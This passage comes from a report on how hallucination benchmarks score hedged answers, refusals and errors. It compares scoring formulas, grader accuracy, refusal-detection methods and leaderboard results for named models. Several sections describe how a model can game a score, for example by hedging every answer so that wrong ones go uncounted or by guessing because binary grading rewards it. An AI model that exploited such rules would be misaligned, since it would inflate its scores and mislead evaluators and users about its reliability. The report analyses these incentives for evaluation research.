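| Count as incorrect | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90% | 56% | 60% |

The replies are identical in every row, but the commit rate varies by 20 points, accuracy on answered questions by 19, and the safe-answer rate by 20. Readers would normally take differences this large between two models as a real difference in behavior.

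Current evaluations use several of these treatments. The SimpleQA rules count a hedge on a single answer as a firm answer. If the 20 hedges were all lists of candidates, the original rules would count them as incorrect and the revised rules would count them as not attempted, so switching to the revised rules would raise the model's accuracy from 56% to 71%. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of how well models search the news, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) both keep SimpleQA's original wording on hedged errors. *Cortex* counts uncertain answers as not attempted, whereas the grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) ignores the wording around an answer and counts even a random guess as an attempt.

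Counting hedged answers as correct when they are right, but not as errors when they are wrong, gives the highest scores and is the easiest rule to exploit. If the model put "probably" in front of all 90 of its answers, the 60 right ones would earn credit and the 30 wrong ones would not count against it. Its accuracy on answered questions and its safe-answer rate would both be 100%.

No treatment is right for every purpose. Counting hedges as not attempted discards ten right answers that a user could have checked, while counting them as firm answers ignores the warning the user got. It is safer to report right hedged answers, wrong hedged answers, policy refusals and abstentions separately, so that readers can work out the rates under the convention they prefer. The separate counts also show, as no row in the table does, that this model's hedged answers are right 50% of the time and its firm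 answers 71% of the time, so its hedges carry some information.

### Keyword lists that mistake answers for refusals

Some studies detect refusals by searching replies for typical phrases instead of using a model grader. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious training, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "cannot", "sorry" and "it is not". This rule would wrongly count an answer such as "Malia and Sasha, and it is not true that he has a son" as a refusal.

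Searching for refusal phrases can also flag real answers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, searched for phrases such as "don't know", "can't" and "unable", and one match was a correctly phrased answer about who features on the Puff Daddy song "Can't Hold Me Down". The problem grows when models reason before they answer. The phrases appeared in only 0.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to trivia questions, compared with 22.1% of its replies to questions that call for step-by-step reasoning. Suresh and colleagues attribute much of that to the reasoning itself, as when the model worked out that a traveller in Dante's *Inferno* "cannot" pass through one circle to reach Saladin.

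Where the phrase appears makes a big difference. The author or authors of *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) read all 67 replies that their filter had flagged in one part of a study of bias, and confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 replies that opened with the phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 with the phrase further in were ordinary answers. Overall, the filter was right 94% of the time. But two of the four mistakes were the only flagged replies from Gemma 3 and Mistral, so every confirmed refusal came from a single model, Llama 3.1. (This check can't show how many refusals the filter missed.)

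Other comparisons with human judgment have given mixed results. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from people who defend computer systems. Its list of patterns matched the majority judgment of human raters on 80% of replies and flagged more refusals than the raters did. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching matched the human raters on 90.0% of replies and a classifier trained for the task on 96.3%, counting only replies on which the raters agreed with each other. The raters tended to split when a model asked for clarification, gave partial help after admitting a limitation, or corrected the premise of the question. Much the same kinds of replies are hard to classify in factual tests.

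### Refusals in the wrong bin

Even after a grader has recognised a refusal, a study can put it in a misleading category. Suresh and colleagues labelled both false answers and "I don't know" as hallucinations, because they wanted to detect whether a reply contained a correct answer. At most about 10% of the replies on their two sets of factual questions contained a refusal phrase, but the same labelling would be badly misleading for a model that declines often. Claude 3 Haiku declined most of SimpleQA and got only about a fifth of the questions wrong, yet it would have a "hallucination rate" of 94.9%.

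*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter and the probability that the letter was right. It counts any reply without a readable choice from A to D as a refusal, without distinguishing whether the model was unsure, followed a content policy or used the wrong format. Most of the refusals came from one set of questions, which asks for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. In most of those refusals, the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

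GPT-5 Nano refused most often, in 18.7% of its replies, while the Claude models almost never refused. These rates don't establish that GPT-5 Nano was the model most aware of its limits, because the Claude models expressed doubt by stating lower probabilities, and many of the refusals from OpenAI's models concerned copyright.

### How often model graders are wrong

On clear-cut replies, model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had two people grade 400 short answers without seeing the model's grades. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. However, the sample contained only answers that the model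 had marked correct or incorrect, so it provides little evidence about hedges and refusals.

Agreement seems to be lower on whether a model answered at all. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a person and a model grader judged whether a model had abstained in 100 replies to unanswerable questions and agreed on 84%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared two model graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,160 replies, and they agreed on 98.2%. In most of the disagreements, Gemini had labelled the reply "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 had given it a definite grade. The overall agreement rate is high mainly because such replies were rare.

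Graders also tend to be too strict with vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, people and the model grader agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader rejected 10.8% that people accepted, for example because they were consistent with the reference but lacked detail, and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 72.0% according to people and 62.1% according to the grader. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also notes that graders that compare replies against a reference can miss correct answers that are less specific than the reference. This penalises sensible caution, such as giving only the decade when the model isn't sure of the exact date.

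The effect of a grader's error rate also depends on how many answers are right. When Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA with a third trainer, the grader marked 56 of the trainer's 1,000 answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right. Those 15 were under 2% of the trainer's right answers but more than a quarter of the answers marked incorrect. As models make fewer real errors, grader mistakes will make up a larger share of what looks like hallucination.

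### Grading confidence on a scale

All of these schemes need a rule for whether a hedge counts as an answer. An alternative is to record whether the answer is right and, separately, the model's stated confidence.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for letting models express degrees of confidence. If each answer in a group has a 60% chance of being right, a model that can only answer or abstain must either state them all as facts, including the 40% that are false, or withhold them all, including the 60% that are true. A model that can hedge can give all the answers and warn users that each might be wrong. In a simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and a fairly typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Even when that ability was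 at the top of the range they found in published results, the model had to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

Hedging everything equally would not help, because a warning that appears on every answer can't tell a user which ones to check. Yona and colleagues want the wording to match the model's internal confidence in each particular answer, by which they mean how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model can meet this standard and still be wrong, if it would confidently give the same false answer every time. (Whether models' stated confidence tracks correctness is a separate question, taken up later.)

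Measuring this from hedging phrases requires turning them into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does so with psycholinguistic research on the ranges of probability that people associate with such phrases. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead ask for a number and grade it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, while a stated probability of 100% scores 0 or 1.

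The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a model for stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, its average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For the 20 hedged replies in the example above, half of them right, stating 50% would score 0.25 per reply, while stating certainty would average 0.5. Stating 50% for every answer would also hurt the score, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right would score 0.25 instead of the average of about 0.05 it would get if the model stated 95%.

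Refusals remain hard to score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence, which gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, so they would have done better by refusing every question. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 69.4% of the questions right. Open questions have no fixed set of options, so there is no obvious probability to assign to a refusal.

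A single Brier score also can't replace separate figures for knowledge and confidence, because better-judged confidence can make up for knowing less. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0%, but both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a score of 0.105.

### Do people take any notice of hedges?

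Giving credit for hedges makes sense only if hedges change what people do, and they may not. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people stop noticing standard disclaimers after seeing them many times, or even trust a system more because the disclaimers make it seem open about its limits. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 21 participants saw information about a model's uncertainty and still didn't verify its responses. Some said they trusted the AI, and others said its responses seemed reliable and thorough.

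But people do seem to respond to a hedge on a specific claim. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI partner was made to hedge on exactly the turns it got wrong. Participants accepted 34% of the wrong turns with these hedges and 59% without them, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. This supports the SimpleQA rule that a general disclaimer earns nothing, but it also gives a reason to grade a wrong answer with a well-placed hedge less harshly than one stated flatly.

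The results were less encouraging when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. About 69% of the hedges were on real errors. Participants accepted 41% of those errors instead of 57%, but their acceptance of correct turns hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. They also accepted slightly more of the errors the model had failed to hedge, 62% instead of 56%. None of these differences was statistically significant. If they are real, the main danger is that people will trust misplaced hedges and assume that answers without hedges are safe.

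## How do evaluation scores combine the two quantities, and what does each score reward?

Leaderboards usually rank models by a single number that combines the commit rate (C) and accuracy on answered questions (A). The formula determines which answering threshold gives a model its best score. That threshold is the chance p of being right at which answering one more question and declining it would give the model the same average score.

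| Score | In terms of C and A | Answering pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | CA | p is above zero |
| Right answers minus L points per error | CA − L × C(1 − A) | p > L / (1 + L) |
| Net score (L = 1) | C(2A − 1) | p > 50% |
| F-score (F) | 2CA / (1 + C) | p > F / 2 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | A | p > A |
| Safe-answer rate | 1 − C(1 − A) | never, but a certain answer costs nothing |
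| Hallucination rate among non-correct responses (lower is better) | C(1 − A) / (1 − CA) | never |

The thresholds for the first three scores follow from the earlier exam calculation, with L set to 0 for overall accuracy and 1 for the net score. Jackson and colleagues rank models on AA-Omniscience by net score, scaled from −100 to 100.

The fraction L / (1 + L) is also the value that A must exceed for the total score to be above zero. With a penalty of 9 points, a model must get more than 90% of its answers right, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested did. But a positive total doesn't mean that every answer was worth giving. In the worked example with 100 questions, the model that answers everything gets 57 right and 43 wrong, for a net score of 14. It would score 40 if it declined the 40 questions on which its chance of being right was below 50%.

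SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two. With R right answers and W wrong ones out of N questions, the score F equals 2R / (N + R + W). Answering one more question, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator. Answering therefore raises the score on average when p is greater than F / 2.

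Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. In fact, a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. The best model they tested, o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8%, so any answer with more than a 22.4% chance would have raised it. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, a 5% chance would have been enough. The F-score therefore encourages less likely guesses in weaker models, whereas a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets the same threshold for every model.

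In the worked example, the F-score peaks at 62.5%, when the model answers the 60 questions in its two best groups. The threshold at that point is 31.25%. Questions in the next group have a 30% chance of a correct answer, slightly below the threshold, so answering them too would lower the F-score to 62.2%.

An extra answer raises accuracy on answered questions (A) only if it is more likely to be right than the average answer so far. This threshold rises as the model gets more selective, so a model maximizes A by answering only the surest question on the test. The safe-answer rate favors declining even that question, because only an answer can introduce a falsehood.

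### A hallucination rate that can rise when a model learns

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not correct. It is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The rate falls when a model declines more of the questions it would get wrong, but it can rise when a model learns the answers to questions it used to decline, because the denominator shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same.

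Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it did not get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. The rate rises to 10 out of 40, or 25%, even though the model knows more and gives the same number of wrong answers. If it had instead learned the answers to the 10 questions it got wrong, the rate would have fallen to zero.

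Answering a question it would otherwise have declined never improves a model's hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not correct. A right answer reduces the denominator by one, and a wrong answer adds one to the numerator. Either way the rate rises, or stays at zero if the answer is right and the model has made no errors. In an extreme case, a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that declines 99 and gets one wrong has a rate of 1%. The rate is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, because if two models get the same number of questions right, it ranks them in the same order as their error rates do.

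This quirk can affect a published ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, with 79% overall accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves 9% that it declined or answered only partially. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / 21, or about 57%. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index of model ability, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

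Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to a third of that remaining 9% and made the same errors as before. Its accuracy would rise to 82%, which adds 0.30 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12 / 18, or 67%, which subtracts 0.48 points. The model would therefore lose about 0.2 points overall despite answering more questions correctly. A model with 30% right and 30% wrong would gain about 0.2 points from the same gain in accuracy, so the problem arises only when accuracy is high.

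The hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, but people also misread it as a share of all answers. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, defines it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions. Its net score is therefore about 14 (54 minus 40). The article reports 13, a difference that rounding can explain.

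The same article gives Claude Opus 4.5 an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, which means that about 33% of its replies were wrong. Both models were therefore right on about 57% of the answers they gave, and their hallucination rates differ because Claude declined more often. Reading 88% and 58% as the chance that a given answer was false would wrongly suggest that Claude's answers were much more reliable.

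### The same two models under each score

The earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA shows how much a model's score depends on the formula. These scores come from the run in which Kalai and colleagues gave the models only the question. The last column shows the scores of a hypothetical model that declines every question.

| Score | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
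| Overall accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| F-score | 23.4% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 per error | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43.5% | 21.1% | undefined |
| Safe-answer rate | 79.2% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct responses | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Overall accuracy is the only score on which o4-mini ranks first. It answered 4.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5-mini and 56 percentage points more incorrectly. If a right answer earns one point, the two models tie when each wrong answer loses 4.6 / 56, or about 0.08 points. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

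GPT-5-mini also does better on the F-score, but only narrowly, because the F-score penalises guessing lightly. Its F-score fell from 23.4% to 22.0% when the model was told to guess. This fits the threshold derived above, since about 9% of the extra answers were right and more than 11.7% had to be right to raise the score.

The silent model comes last on overall accuracy and the F-score, and first on every other score that is defined for it.

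### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use the scoring rule in the first row of that table, and that this helps explain why hallucination persists. They begin with a short proof that declining is never the best choice under binary grading, where each reply earns 1 or 0 and every way of declining earns 0.

The proof concerns a test-taker who knows this rule but may know nothing about the answer. The test-taker assigns a probability to each possible set of replies the grader would accept. Each set contains at least one substantive reply, because declining never earns a point. The substantive replies' probabilities of being right must therefore add up to at least 1. There are finitely many plausible replies, so at least one has a probability above zero. That reply has a positive expected score, while declining has an expected score of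 zero.

For a stranger's birthday, naming any date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is enough to give guessing a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". The proof doesn't depend on how a model finds its answers. According to OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper, it also applies to models that search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing. It doesn't apply to questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer. For example, one question in the Bias Benchmark for QA asks whether a Christian or a Muslim was the likely bomber when the only information is that both ran from the scene.

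To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for declining:

- GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH
- BBH and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas
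- SWE-bench, in which models repair real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in dozens of fields

WildBench was the exception. It uses a model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than a fabricated answer.

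Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, or how closely each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reject calibration as a substitute for counting hallucinations, because a model that answered every question falsely with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated.

The review's criticism is strongest for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model supplies an answer that a reader might believe without checking. In announcing AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new features for a program. A programmer can test a repair and discard it if it fails, but someone who asks when something happened usually has no such check. Leaderboards have also changed a little since 2025. Artificial Analysis now gives some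 weight to the hallucination rate, though for a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam its index still counts only correct answers.

### Can a score discourage a useful fix?

Scores affect model behavior because developers use benchmark results to choose training data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, then checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it responds that it doesn't know. They tested the method on all of SimpleQA in February 2026, without mentioning any scoring rule to the models.

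| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Net score, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. For GPT-5, the error rate (accuracy minus net score) fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by 7 points. Most people would accept that trade for factual questions, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

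This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experimental study of invented references, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them empirically. GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist the incentive, because OpenAI released it with a 63% refusal rate on SimpleQA when most major benchmarks gave no credit for declining.

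*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models and that incentives can change only how it shows on the surface. Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since they argue that training a model to predict text produces errors about facts that appear rarely in the data, and changing a score can't supply those facts. But incentives can still change how many false statements users see. GPT-5-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers when told to guess, with the same architecture and knowledge. An incentive with the opposite effect would spare users most of the false statements, even if the gaps in the model's knowledge remained.

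### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in each question, rather than a single better penalty. A model then has the rule available before it answers or declines. The rule can penalize errors, for example by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer. It can instead reward declining, for example by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

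These two versions give the same incentive. If declining scores t in the first version, subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. In both versions, answering then gives a higher average score than declining when p, the probability of being right, is above 75%. Terven and colleagues use a third version, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and declining scores 0, so the average gain from answering is p − t.

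The versions produce different leaderboard scores, though. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests how open models respond to stated scoring rules, reports its results on two scales because the possible gain over always declining shrinks as the threshold rises. If declining earns 0.9, a model that always declines scores 0.9 and a perfect one scores 1. On this scale, the GPT-5-mini replies above would score 0.73, which looks high but is well below the score for always declining. On the penalty scale, the same replies score −1.71 per question.

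When penalties are hidden, it is also impossible for one policy to score well on every evaluation. The table below shows total scores for the first model in the worked example at three answering thresholds, with its knowledge held fixed.

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 57 | 14 | −330 |
| Threshold 50% | 50 | 40 | −40 |
| Threshold 90% | 38 | 36 | 20 |

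Each policy scores best in one column. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a developer has to pick one policy and accept a bad result on tests that use another penalty. If the question does state it, one model can switch policies and get the best result in all three columns. OpenAI's 2025 paper calls this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it from right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

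Some human exams have penalised wrong answers and explained the penalty in their instructions, including the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. OpenAI's paper recommends adding such instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place on every other benchmark.

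However, chatbot users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary questions are more realistic in this respect, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could follow every stated penalty and still guess freely when a user just asks for a date. Evaluators need questions with an open rubric to test whether a model can adjust its threshold, and questions without one to find the threshold it uses by default. This report discusses experiments with open rubrics later.

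The harm an error does also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, which could injure people if it is too high. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as "somewhat arbitrary". Kalai and colleagues argue that grading is objective as long as the question states the threshold, even if someone chose that threshold at random. Stating the threshold is fair to the models, but it doesn't settle how to rank them. Leaderboard maintainers still have to choose which penalties to include and how to average them, and a model that is best at a penalty of 1 may not be best at 9. Publishing the score at each penalty avoids that choice and lets readers use the score that suits their purpose.

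### What is silence worth?

Any score that gives zero for declining and subtracts points for errors ranks a model that never answers, which nobody would pay for, above every model with a negative total. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come 4th of the 36 they tested in 2025. In the open-rubric tests by Kalai and colleagues, it would have outscored all four models at penalties of 3 and 9.

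Penalizing a model for declining to answer has the same effect on rankings as choosing a smaller penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L and declining loses d. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining when p, the probability of being right, is above (L − d) / (1 + L). With L at 1 and d at 0.2, the threshold is 40%, down from 50% when declining has no penalty. Adding 0.2 to all three values gives 1.2 for a right answer, −0.8 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which ranks models exactly as an error penalty of two-thirds of a point would. A model that always declines therefore still beats any model that scores below zero on the new scale.

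If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a model is wrong more often than right, its users would be better off on average without its answers, so a silent model should rank higher. That rank is misleading only if the penalty overstates the harm, or if readers take the score as a measure of ability. In practice, the problem has been small on AA-Omniscience. The model that attempted the fewest questions in the 2025 test still attempted 42% of them, and the best current model's net score of 67 is far above zero.

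Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties depend only on the reply a model chooses, not on how it distributes probability across the possible replies. His Distributional Correctness Score uses the probability that the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know" option. The basic version subtracts the total probability on the wrong options from the probability on the right one, then multiplies the result by one minus the probability on "I don't know". A model scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the right answer, −1 if it puts it all on a wrong answer, and 0 if it puts it all on "I don't know".

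Burns gives an example of two models that both put 40% on the right option, which is their top choice. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or 0.12. Overall accuracy and the net score would give both models full marks for this question.

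He tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, all six models had negative scores. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which its accuracy was 67.8%. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B had a net score of almost exactly zero but a Distributional Correctness Score of −0.34, because it put a lot of probability on false options even when it didn't choose them.

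The score gives more detail about a model's uncertainty than the net score does, but it doesn't reward reporting that uncertainty honestly. Suppose a model's best option has a chance q of being right, and the model puts probability x on it and the rest on "I don't know". Its average score is (2q − 1)x², which is highest at x = 100% if q is above 50%, and at x = 0 if q is below 50%. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.20 by putting 100% on its answer and only 0.07 by putting 60% on it. Training a model to maximise the score would therefore produce the same all-or-nothing policy as the net score, with the same 50% threshold. Weighting errors more heavily raises the threshold, just as a larger penalty does. Burns accepts that the score isn't a proper scoring rule, one that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities most. The score also requires access to a model's probabilities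 and a fixed list of options, so it doesn't suit a test like SimpleQA.

All these formulas treat declining as at least as good as being wrong. OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Users may not share this ranking. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 replies to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The researchers had checked that half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

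In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. They still rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals, but made no significant difference for people who saw four.

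If used as a score, these satisfaction ratings would encourage guessing even more than overall accuracy does. Overall accuracy gives zero to both wrong answers and refusals, so a model gains nothing from an answer that is certain to be wrong. The satisfaction ratings would score even that answer above a refusal. But satisfaction is a poor measure of the harm an error does. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves, didn't know for certain which answers were false, and never had to act on any of them. Someone who missed a tax deadline because of a false answer would probably rate it lower than a refusal.

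Participants also didn't trust the system more for refusing, and they rated its remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. That rating was correct, because exactly half of the answers were true in every group. The researchers had assigned the refusals to questions in rotation, so the refusals were unrelated to what the system knew. All the systems had a net score of zero, and the ones that refused more gave fewer right answers. The study therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a model that declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong. But it suggests that developers who train models on users' immediate ratings will push them toward answering, whatever penalty the benchmarks apply.

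## What do commit rates and accuracy look like in current models?

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience on nearly every major new model and publishes overall accuracy and a net score. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered wrong. We can then calculate the commit rate and the safe-answer rate, with a small uncertainty about partial answers.

### How the test works

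Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The questions are meant to require expert knowledge, and the team tested each one on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Every answer is short, such as a name, a date or a number.

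The models get no search engine, documents or other tools. They are told to reply with just the answer, and to be clear if they don't know it or need more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The paper summarises this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence or a penalty. A model therefore can't infer from the prompt that answering raises its expected net score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The request for just the answer also leaves little room for hedges such as "probably", so the commit rates mostly measure how often models give a bare answer rather than say they don't know.

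In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed questions that models had become too good at, dropped the 600 public questions, corrected some others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Where models stood in November 2025

When the benchmark came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models tested, at 39% each. Their hallucination rates, which count wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, were 81% and 64%. Applied to the remaining 61% of questions, those rates mean that GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 answered 39% wrongly, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

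Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% right and 31% wrong. Only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero. Every other model gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% of the questions right and had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%. (The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues also gives the rate as 28% in one place.) Jackson and colleagues class it as lower in knowledge but higher in reliability. It was more reliable in the sense that it asserted far fewer falsehoods, but its definite answers were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the 84% of questions it didn't get right, or 22% of all questions, so only about 42% of its definite answers were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5.

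Larger models tended to be more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. The older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it declined more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The best model depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

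### The results in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score. At its highest effort setting, it gets 79% of the version 1.1 questions right and about 12% wrong, so it answers at least 91% of them. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

The table also includes models from the last year of version 1, which can be compared with each other but not with the first three rows. C leaves out partial answers, and a dash marks a value that can't be calculated from the published hallucination rate.

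| Model | Version | Net score | Right | Wrong | C | A | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 87% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 43 to 64 | 45–65% | 1–2% | 47–67% | 95–98% | 98–99% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.1 | – | – | at most 8% | – | – | at least 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 44 | 44–72% | 0–28% | 44–100% | 72–100% | 72–100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 91% | 74% | 76% |
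| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 85% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 16 | 56% | 40% | 96% | 58% | 60% |
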